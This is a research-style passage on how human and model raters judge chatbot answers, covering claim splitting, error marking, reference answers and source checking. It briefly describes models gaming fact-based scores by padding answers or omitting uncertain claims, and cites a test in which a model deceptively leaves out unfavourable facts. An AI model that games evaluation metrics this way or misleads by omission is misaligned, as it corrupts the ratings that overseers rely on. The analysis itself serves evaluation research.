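*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this formula common. Freelancers checked biographies by three early language models against Wikipedia. One of the models drafted the list of claims, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and each biography cost about $4 to check. Splitting sentences into claims mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed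 supported and unsupported information, so a verdict on a whole sentence would often have been partly wrong.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the formula and its three assumptions, which are that each verdict is beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Equal weighting is hard to defend for many questions people ask a chatbot. If an answer about a medicine gave nine correct background facts and one dangerously wrong dose, it would score 90%.

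The formula is also easy to exploit. If the chatbot added that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France, its score would rise from 75% to 80%. A model could also leave out every low-confidence claim, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that answers with fewer facts may score higher.

A developer could instead reject any answer that contains a wrong claim. That removes the reward for padding, but the more claims a flawless answer has, the more likely raters are to reject it by mistake. If raters mark 5% of correct claims as wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will reject 34% of flawless answers with eight claims and 74% of those with 26.

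### How closely raters agree

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of whole texts with judgements of their parts. Experienced freelancers assessed whether 120 long summaries of science fiction stories or biomedical articles were faithful to the originals. Under one protocol, they gave each summary a single rating. Under the other, they judged whether each clause was faithful, and the share of faithful clauses became the score. Three people judged each summary under each protocol. The table gives the standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale.

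| Summaries of | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copied wording | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The largest drop is the least certain, because the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with different raters. Averaging judgments over many clauses also narrows the spread of scores by itself. The summaries had more than 200 words, or roughly 20 clauses. If raters approved each clause at random with 80% probability, the standard deviation of their scores would be only about 9 points, even though they would agree only by chance on which clauses were wrong.

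A smaller test gives better evidence that raters can judge single clauses well. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Raters who had the story judged 93% of the clauses correctly and agreed fairly well on individual clauses. Highlighting relevant passages hardly changed their accuracy. Each clause took a median of 41 seconds, so a 20-clause summary would take roughly 15 minutes.

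Raters could save time by judging only some of the clauses. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of each rater's judgements, roughly nine in ten pairs of summaries kept the same order as in the full ranking (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89). This agreement is partly due to overlap, since the full set includes the half. Using half the judgements also increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%.

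Sampling claims works worst when errors are rare. A rater who judges half the claims has an even chance of not seeing an answer's only mistake. Giving each of three raters their own random half, as Krishna and colleagues did, lowers the chance that all three miss it to one in eight.

### Agreement is not protection from polish

Raters who are all swayed by fluent prose will also agree with each other, so closer agreement doesn't show that splitting an answer into claims makes polish less persuasive. The most relevant comparison is in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), which had crowd workers from one pool judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles under four protocols.

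In the claim-by-claim protocol, the researchers split a reference summary into atomic claims, and workers marked which of them each system's summary contained. "Taste" in the table is the score workers gave a summary without seeing the article. The correlations are across the 12 systems. An agreement score of 0 is chance level, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What workers saw and judged | Correlation with taste | Correlation with length | Agreement |
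|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, one score | – | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Summary and article, one score | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Summary and reference summary, one score | −0.06 | −0.55 | 0.27 |
| Summary and the reference's claims, one at a time | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.76 |

Workers who had the article ranked the systems almost exactly as they did without it, and favoured long summaries. Judging claim by claim removed the link with taste, but so did giving a single score against the reference summary. The reference is therefore enough to explain the change. The clear benefit of splitting was that agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.76.

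The low correlation with length proves little, because the researchers had adjusted the claim scores to reduce the influence of length. The workers were also checking whether a summary contained certain facts, which is easier than deciding whether a chatbot's claims are true.

Nobody seems to have shown that splitting answers into claims by itself makes human raters less swayed by polish. A direct test would give two groups of raters plain and polished versions of the same wrong answers. One group would judge whole answers, and the other would judge lists of the claims in them. If splitting works, polish should raise the false approval rate less in the second group.

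Judging claims in a list probably reduces the influence of presentation only partly. A list removes headings, flattering adjectives and smooth transitions, but it doesn't make a false claim sound less plausible. To a rater who can't check, "The Eiffel Tower is a steel structure" reads as naturally as the true statement that it is wrought iron. Many interfaces, including the one that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used, also display the full text beside the claims, so its style can still influence the verdicts.

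### Marking errors inside the text

Translation researchers use a related method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), that leaves the text whole. Trained experts highlight each error, grade it as minor or major, and label its type, such as terminology or style. A common formula subtracts one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

By that formula, the Eiffel Tower answer would score −10 if both its errors were major. If the chatbot repeated the whole paragraph, the score would fall to −20, but the share of correct claims would stay at 75%. Counting errors therefore penalises longer answers even when their error rate is the same. If raters used the share of correct claims instead, a chatbot could raise its score by padding the answer with correct but unnecessary claims.

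Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a quicker version in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters highlight errors and grade their severity but don't classify them. They use a special tag to record anything the translation leaves out. They then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their highlights still visible. The score avoids the problem of length, but it also lets raters' overall impressions influence the result again.

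The researchers tested both methods on translations from English into German. The median time per passage, averaged over raters, was 34 seconds for Error Span Annotation and 49 for MQM. The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the other raters. Both methods ranked 95% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as an earlier, independent set of MQM ratings.

Some of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking. The researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, which should be hard to miss. Raters using Error Span Annotation marked them in 56% of cases, compared with 76% for the MQM experts. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, so they often noticed the problem without marking it.

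There is also weak evidence from translation that marking errors may reduce the influence of fluency. Raters in an earlier evaluation, who gave only an overall score, placed the professional human translation in the second-ranked group of systems, while independent MQM ratings put it clearly first. Most of the errors that MQM experts found in it concerned fluency and style, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that overall scores are more sensitive to such errors. But different people did the two sets of ratings, and the argument holds only if the human translation really was the best.

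### When a model marks the errors first

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, so a developer might have a model highlight likely ones in advance. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Raters could delete, change or add highlights before giving their own score. Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. Time per passage fell much less, from 58 seconds to 52, because assisted raters ended up with more than three times as many marked errors. These per-passage times are not comparable with the medians above.

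Raters could accept the model's highlights without thinking and stop looking for other errors. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues again planted nonsense in some translations and made sure the model's highlights didn't cover it. Assisted raters marked it in 71% of cases, against 56% for raters without assistance. They also seemed to notice that the model had missed something. They kept 84% of its highlights in the document just before such a test and 73% in the document just after it.

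However, assisted raters scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted raters. They also gave lower scores overall, averaging 76.7 compared with 81.8. The highlights may have made raters more suspicious of all translations without helping them tell good ones from bad ones.

A model can also highlight correct words. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, added false error marks to words in which three earlier raters had found no errors. Professional translators then reviewed all the marks without knowing where they came from. They left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, and one translator left 78.8%. Starting from a model's highlights brought raters closer to the researchers' best available ratings, but saved only 12% of their time for one language pair and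 2% for the other.

Highlights may also lead raters to share a model's preference for its own output. GPT-4 produced one of the sets of translations that Zouhar and colleagues tested. That set came first both in GPT-4's assessment and in the ratings of people who saw GPT-4's highlights.

Suggestions had a much stronger influence in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked them to assign themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to excerpts from community conversations. In the main dataset, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds when a model suggested labels, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference.

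The suggestions changed the labels far more than the speed. Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. They also felt more confident, but did no better or worse on simple questions testing whether they understood the task. Grading GPT-4 against the labels from workers who saw its suggestions, rather than from those who didn't, would have raised the same model's score from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

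The results may differ from those of the translation studies because the tasks differ. Themes are open to interpretation, so a worker can often find a reason to accept a suggestion, while a professional translator can see that random words are wrong. The question of whether the Eiffel Tower is steel has a definite answer, but a rater who doesn't know it may rely on a suggestion, as the crowd workers did. If a model supplies most of the verdicts on a list, the person is mainly approving the model's judgments.

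### What a list of claims leaves out

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is correct. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who has never played chess and truthfully says they have never lost a game. Likewise, an answer could score 100% if it lists a drug's benefits but omits its main risk, or if it accurately describes the two trials in which the drug worked but omits five in which it failed.

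To catch omissions, someone has to list what a good answer should contain and check the answer against that list. *DECOR* (2026) describes an automated test for deceptive answers that splits up the background information given to a model, rather than its reply. In one case, a model had to promote a new college that lacked strong job placement and elite partnerships. The reply said only that the college was "actively expanding" its partnerships. Each background fact had its own entry, so the omission was easy to spot. For an ordinary question, a developer would need an expert to write such a list.

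Splitting an answer into claims also breaks the links between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built false stories by putting true events in the wrong order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the story puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

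Researchers tested whether model judges could tell 1,303 accurate summaries from reordered ones, using a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, scored 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole and 50.5 when it used the FActScore method of checking facts one by one. The test involved no human raters, but a person who sees only a list of isolated facts would also be unable to see how the summary connects them. To judge whether a conclusion follows, raters have to read the connected text, which exposes them to its style again.

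### Mistakes made in the splitting

Whoever splits the answer into claims can change what it says, just as a neutral rewriter can. For example, a careless splitter might write only that the Empire State Building is taller than the Eiffel Tower. Raters would correctly approve that claim, but it would leave out the answer's error about the record, and the answer's score would rise from 75% to 88%.

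The score also depends on how finely an answer is split, because that changes the number of claims. *Molecular Facts* cites an earlier comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. Developers who compare two models therefore need to split both models' answers the same way.

Models that split text into claims can add material too. *FIZZ* (2024) warns that they often produce claims from their own knowledge instead of the text, and uses another model to filter out claims that the text doesn't support. Models can also lose details. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) require each claim to assert only one thing, and the list as a whole to cover the original, keep every name, date and number, and avoid repetition. In their example, a splitter produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a repair step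 replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein".

*DecMetrics* (2025) proposes automatic measures of similar qualities, including whether the original text supports each claim. In a rating protocol, "supports" has to mean that the answer made the claim, not that the claim is true.

Qualifiers are especially easy to lose. For example, "the drug reduced pain in adults over 60" can be shortened to "the drug reduced pain", which is a much broader claim. *TriQua* (2026) keeps each qualifier attached to the fact it limits. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a different safeguard, in which a model rechecks each small claim with the full original claim as context.

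Splitting doesn't reliably make model judges more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller fact-checking models, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When the model received the same general evidence for every claim, splitting made little difference on one dataset and lowered accuracy on another. Human raters may have the same difficulty if they have to check 30 claims against one long document.

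## Showing raters a reference answer

After an answer is split into claims, raters still need to know which claims are true. A *reference answer*, prepared in advance, can supply some of that knowledge. Raters compare the model's answer with it instead of relying on how convincing the model sounds.

Suppose a user asks for the chance of getting at least one six in two rolls of a fair die. The reference could take any of these forms:

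- A *key* contains only the right result, 11/36.
- A *model solution* is a complete good answer. Here it would explain that the chance of no six is 5/6 on one roll and 25/36 on two, so the chance of at least one six is 1 − 25/36 = 11/36.
- A *list of points* tells raters what to look for, in this case the 5/6, the 25/36, the subtraction and the result.

With an answer key, raters can check the result and ignore the prose around it. With a worked solution, they can find the step where a fluent answer goes wrong. With a list of points the answer should cover, they can spot omissions, which are easy to miss in an answer that reads smoothly.

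Raters can't use a reference answer to check the rest of a response. The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) tell annotators to accept a response that contains any of the listed answers, usually without checking its other claims. Annotators agreed well under these rules, with a kappa of at least 0.75, but a response with the right name and a false date could still pass.

The evidence that references make people less susceptible to polish is indirect. In Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' experiment, showing raters a reference summary removed the link between their scores and their taste. In another study, hedges hardly affected the nine people who had reference answers. Neither study measured how often people approve polished wrong answers with and without a reference.

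Raters can also still be strict or lenient when they have a reference answer. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), people who knew a set of novels scored a model's answers to 191 questions about them, with a reference beside each answer. Longer answers did not score noticeably higher. But one answer about *Persuasion* received 6.25 and 7.5 out of 10 from two raters, and 1 from both a third rater and a panel of four.

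### Two translation studies that disagree

The closest study of how references affect raters comes from machine translation. Evaluators often show raters a human translation instead of the original text, so that people who don't know the source language can judge the machine's output.

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether the choice of human reference translation changes the ratings. The test set had 100 machine translations of Chinese sentences into English, with four professional translations of each sentence. Twenty English speakers worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation as its reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five other raters, who knew Chinese, compared the machine translations with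 the originals.

The group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Pairs of raters with the same reference agreed slightly more often than pairs with different ones (kappa of 0.197 against 0.163). The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when the reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself".

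Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters. But they picked sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary sentences.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found errors in the confidence intervals and reported that the corrected intervals for the two kappas overlapped. They also noted that the average scores of individual raters who saw the same reference differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76-point difference between the groups.

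That comparison is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because an average over five raters should vary less than one rater's average. Judging by the spread within the groups, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. The references may therefore have had some effect, unless the groups happened to differ in strictness.

Ma and colleagues then had crowd workers score the same machine translations both against an ordinary reference and against a professional translator's correction of that same translation. The correction changes only the machine's errors, so a translation loses no points for harmless differences in wording. If ordinary references lead raters to mark down unusual wording, some translations should score much lower against them than against the corrections.

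Few did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts shared words and phrases, correlated with the correction-based scores at only 0.399 for Chinese and 0.588 for Spanish. Differences in wording evidently affect people's scores much less than they affect BLEU's.

One translation scored badly because its reference contained a mistake. A machine translation of "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" also received a low score. The reference was "Un hombre sincero", which has a different meaning, but Ma and colleagues considered both correct.

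The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues averaged at least 15 ratings per translation and found that references barely change the overall ranking. But a correlation can't show whether references lower all scores together, and a reference can still greatly lower the score of an individual correct translation. That matters for training data, where each comparison may have only one or a few raters.

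### Model judges with references

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested references on model judges. Eleven open-weight models compared pairs of answers for which human preferences already existed. With references from GPT-4o, average agreement between the judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%, and agreement with the human preferences rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. The increase in agreement with human preferences matters more, because judges given the same reference can agree with each other by repeating its mistakes.

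In one of the five test sets, the worse answers have attractive features, such as an engaging tone or better formatting, but don't follow the instruction. The judges' accuracy on this set rose from 67.8% to 74.9%.

Judges needed instructions for using the reference. An older prompt that gave them one with little guidance raised average accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Shi and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The last instruction deters padding but may also penalise useful additions. Stronger judges gained less. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with references it had written itself.

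A reference answer can also make a judge less generous. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) had models grade an electronics quiz out of 100 and compared their grades with the lecturer's.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade relative to the lecturer's, with the lecturer's solution | +0.2 | +0.3 |
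| The same, without the solution | +6.4 | +8.0 |
| Average size of the gap per student, with the solution | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| The same, without the solution | 10.2 | 8.6 |

The solution removed nearly all the overgrading, but it hardly brought Gemini's grades for individual students closer to the lecturer's. It mostly made Gemini stricter, which for raters is called moving the cut-off. The test covered one quiz in a class of about 15 students with one lecturer, so it is weak evidence about other subjects.

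### When a wrong answer looks more like the reference

Two models answer the question about the die. Answer A counts outcomes: "Of the 36 possible pairs of rolls, 6 start with a six and 6 end with one. The double six is in both groups, so 11 pairs qualify, or about 31%." Answer B uses the same method as the reference answer but subtracts incorrectly at the end: "The chance of no six is 5/6 on one roll and 25/36 on two. 1 − 25/36 = 9/36, or 25%."

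A rater gives one mark for each item on the list of points.

| Point | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| No six on one roll: 5/6 | 0 | 1 |
| No six on two rolls: 25/36 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtracts from 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result: 11/36 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** |

The wrong answer gets three marks and the correct one gets one. A rater who didn't notice that 11/36 is about 31% would give the correct answer no marks. With a model solution instead of the list, a hurried rater could still favor the wrong answer, B, because it matches the solution line for line until the last step. With an answer key, a rater would reach the right verdict here, but would also pass an answer that reached 11/36 through faulty reasoning.

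Speech research shows that a reference can lower scores even for good work. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) asked listeners to rate computer-generated speech from 0 to 100, with a labelled human recording as the reference. The same recording appeared unlabelled among the samples. The best Tamil system averaged 71.4 and the unlabelled human recording 85.2, yet listeners who compared the two without knowing which was which slightly preferred the system.

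In a version of the test without the labelled reference, the scores were 76.6 and 78.7. Part of the original gap may have come from listeners who recognised the human recording and gave it high marks. But the system's score also rose by five points, which suggests that listeners had been marking it down for sounding different from the reference.

### Wrong, dated and partial references

A reference answer from 2017 would name Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president. Raters who trusted it today would reject the correct answer and accept the outdated one, so a bad reference can raise both the false rejection rate and the false approval rate.

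Model judges sometimes disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by those references. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1.

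Judges can still grade a correct answer correctly if they ignore a wrong reference. Ignoring the reference makes grading worse when the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is out of date, although Lee and colleagues found that judges deferred to the reference more readily on facts that change quickly. Human raters who don't know the subject lack the knowledge to overrule a reference, whether it is right or wrong.

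Even the choice between two defensible references can change a result. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. They scored the work of two human annotators from 0 to 100, as if the annotators were competing systems.

| | Against the benchmark's own reference | Against a fresh expert reference |
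|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Annotator B | 88.8 | 86.8 |

A's lead disappeared because the benchmark's reference was partly a copy of A's work. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time. The size of this effect may not carry over to chatbots' answers, but the same circularity could arise if a developer took the reference from one of the models being compared.

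### Reducing the pull of the reference

If the counting method were added as a second reference, raters would accept answer A, because an answer could then match either solution. For model judges, the gains from extra references are small and soon level off. Shi and colleagues had judges vote after seeing references from different models, and average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. References from similar models may also take the same approach and leave out the same alternatives.

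A developer can instead show raters only the reference answer's results, with equivalent forms such as "11/36, or about 31%", so that raters have no reference wording to match responses against. This works for questions with definite results but not for requests such as advice on how to tell a child about a death in the family, where much of the quality depends on the wording.

Another option is to show raters the reference after they have judged whether the answer is correct. They may then change their verdict if they can name the claim that is wrong. Saying that the reference does it differently wouldn't count as a reason. The developer keeps both verdicts and can see how often the reference changed raters' minds, and in which direction. This order seems untested for ratings of AI answers. It takes longer than a single judgement, and some raters may defend their first verdict instead of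 reconsidering it.

A possible remedy, based on the corrections that Ma and colleagues used, is to have an expert edit the model's own answer, changing only what is wrong, and to show raters the answer beside the corrected version. An unusual but correct answer would stay unchanged. This takes more work than using a reference answer, because the expert has to correct every answer separately, whereas one reference serves every answer to the same question.

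### Who can write the reference

A reference helps only if its writer knows more than the raters or has more time to work out the answer. The writer could be the lecturer for a quiz, or a specialist, whose time is expensive, for a medical question. Writers should not see the answers being compared, so that they can't tailor the reference to one of them. In a study by Shi and colleagues, an expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references using only the original instructions, and GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4% on the test set with attractive wrong answers.

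A stronger model can write references cheaply. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 of them. However, the quality of the references affects how much they help. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, references from GPT-4o raised its accuracy from 83.2% to 85.6%, while those from a much smaller model raised it only to 83.4%.

A judge can also write its own reference before looking at the answers. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this made model judges much better at spotting wrong answers when they had solved the problem correctly. When they had solved it incorrectly, they compared the answers with their own wrong one and could penalise correct answers. People who work out an answer before rating would run the same risk.

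For the hardest tasks, the reference answer may have to come from a model only as capable as the one being evaluated, and that model may make the same errors. If two writers work independently and reach the same answer, that offers some reassurance, particularly if they used different methods. If they disagree, the developer can leave the question out until someone settles it.

Fomicheva and Specia advised dropping the reference in most cases and comparing the translation with the original text. Ma and colleagues object that this takes longer and that far fewer people are qualified to do it. For a chatbot's factual claims, the nearest equivalent is to have raters check the sources.

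## Requiring raters to check the sources

Many chatbots now cite web pages, so raters can often check an answer against its own sources, without a reference answer. Under the strictest rule, raters may approve a claim only after opening its source and finding the passage that supports it. This should make polish less persuasive, because the quality of an answer's writing doesn't affect whether the cited page supports its claims.

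### A supported claim can be false

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower is made of steel and cites a travel blog that makes the same mistake. If it instead writes that the tower is made of wrought iron but cites a page about ticket prices, the claim is true but the source doesn't support it. Raters who judge only whether the cited source supports the claim will approve the first claim and reject the second.

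In a common test of support, from a 2022 paper by Rashkin and colleagues, raters put "According to the source" in front of a sentence and ask whether the result is correct. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, trained their raters to use this test in two ways. A citation is *precise* if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, and a sentence is *covered* if its citations together support every claim in it. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini wrote that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The citation was precise because the cited passage confirmed that the film used the song, but the sentence was not covered because the passage did not confirm the 2013 release.

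The test still leaves room for judgement. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five model judges check the citations in the same set of answers, and the share each judge marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 claims that people had already labelled, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims and 46% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and 3%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.4 for the lenient judge and 1.2 for the strict one, so they differed much more in strictness than in their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Human raters may vary in the same way unless their instructions define support precisely.

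### The GopherCite protocol

GopherCite was a question-answering system that DeepMind built in 2022. It searched Google, wrote a short answer and backed it with a quotation from one of the pages it found. The software forced quotations to match the page word for word. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how they collected ratings:

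1. The screen showed a question and two answers. Each answer had its claim in a blue box and its evidence, a page title and a quotation, in a grey box.
2. Raters marked whether each claim was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation.
3. They marked whether the evidence *supported* the claim. It had to convince them, without any further information, that the whole answer was true. If they happened to know that the answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported.
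4. They chose the better answer or declared a tie. An answer that was both plausible and supported had to beat one that wasn't. Otherwise raters could consider helpfulness, the length of the evidence and the fluency of the English.
5. They explained their choice in at least seven words.

Fluency could therefore decide a comparison only when support and plausibility had not. But the protocol was less strict than requiring raters to open the source. Raters saw only the passage the model had picked, the interface hid the page's address, and the instructions forbade outside searches. The instructions also told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

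Menick and colleagues selected raters by how often they agreed with the researchers. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The 24 people who matched the researchers at least 85% of the time joined the pool, which grew to 113 after three more rounds. This kind of selection makes raters apply the rules consistently, but it can also favor people who share the researchers' blind spots.

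Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions, compared with 83.5% for human answers and evidence from the dataset. For 121 questions that needed an explanation, GopherCite's figure was 67%. Using a reward model trained on the ratings to pick the best of 64 answers to each factual question raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 50% to 80%.

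Truthfulness didn't improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters who had lists of correct and incorrect answers judged only 22.2% to be both true and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original model without quotations. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan as support. The raters' comments suggested they knew that such claims weren't literally true.

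The format encourages this error. If no page denies that Red Bull gives people wings, the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so supported answers are probably false less often on ordinary questions.

Another comparison suggests that separating claims from evidence may help. To compare GopherCite with Reddit users, the researchers merged each claim and its quotation into a single text and stopped asking raters whether the evidence supported the claim. They found that raters then often based their preferences on an answer's structure rather than its content. This is weak evidence because the competing answers also changed, and nobody showed raters the same answers in both formats.

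The web-browsing model WebGPT also linked claims to quotations. It ran several searches for each question, collected short extracts and combined supported claims into a longer answer. Raters judged that answer as a whole, whereas Menick and colleagues measured how often individual claims had support.

### Quotations are quicker to check but less useful

Worledge and colleagues timed raters as they checked citations in five versions of each answer. GPT-4 first answered a question almost entirely in quotations. It then rewrote the answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter answer that drew conclusions from the quotations, and as an answer with added information. For the fifth version, GPT-4 answered freely and software looked for citations afterwards. No rater checked citations for more than one version of the same answer, so raters could not save time by remembering the sources.

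Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, even though a paraphrase is supposed to convey the same information. Sentences from the free answers took about three times as long as quoted ones. Raters only need to check that a quotation keeps the meaning it had in its original context, while a paraphrase also requires them to compare the meaning of two differently worded passages. Extra citations explain some of the delay, since cited sentences averaged 1.2 citations in the quoted answers and 3.1 in the free ones.

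The versions also differed in how often their citations failed to support a whole sentence.

| Version of the answer | Sentences without full support | Share of those with no citation at all |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 10% | 68% |
| Paraphrase | 11% | 29% |
| Conclusions drawn from the quotations | 15% | 20% |
| Added information | 24% | 42% |
| Free answer, citations found afterwards | 57% | 68% |

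Raters can see at a glance that a sentence has no citation, but they have a harder time noticing that a citation supports only half of a sentence, which was the most common problem in the paraphrases and in the answers that drew conclusions.

Raters found the quoted answers less useful than the freer ones. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and their directors but never answered the question, while the version that drew conclusions began with "No". A developer who rewarded only quotations would get responses that are easy to check but sometimes fail to answer the question.

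Worledge and colleagues report that raters found free answers as much as 200% more useful than plain extracts from sources. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale ran only from 1 to 3. Raters also didn't necessarily know whether an answer was correct when they scored its usefulness, so part of the difference may arise because fluent prose is persuasive.

### When a model finds the evidence

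Raters need much more time if they have to find the evidence themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers research 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and judge whether each was accurate. The workers judged about 25 sentences an hour, and 75.1% of their verdicts matched those of trained fact-checkers.

The Google DeepMind team also built an assistant that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote of unassisted raters got 71.3% right. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether the assistant could still help people judge these sentences.

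The researchers divided raters into ten groups and showed each group a different part of the assistant's output, or none of it. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the groups. The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
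| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing search results and quotations without the assistant's verdict made raters more accurate when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped even more when the assistant was right, but it also led many raters to repeat the assistant's mistakes. Showing the confidence score too did not prevent this. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also made raters less accurate when the assistant was wrong, while a verdict alone had no statistically clear effect.

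Two other displays made little difference. Raters who saw only search results, without selected quotations, were right 68.7% of the time. Those who saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" were right 64.9% of the time, possibly because that display had twice as much text as any other and some raters ignored it.

There is strong evidence that showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict misled them (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing quotations is less certain, because p = 0.023 is weak evidence when a team tests nine displays. The paper also reports accuracy without separating false approvals from false rejections, so it is unclear whether the quotations helped raters tell what to approve from what to reject or mainly changed how strict they were.

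In a later round, quotations no longer gave a clear advantage on the difficult sentences. By then the pool had more experience, and unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from following the assistant's mistakes.

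Every assistance display made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Across the ten groups, raters judged about 14 sentences an hour from a set where the assistant was relatively unsure.

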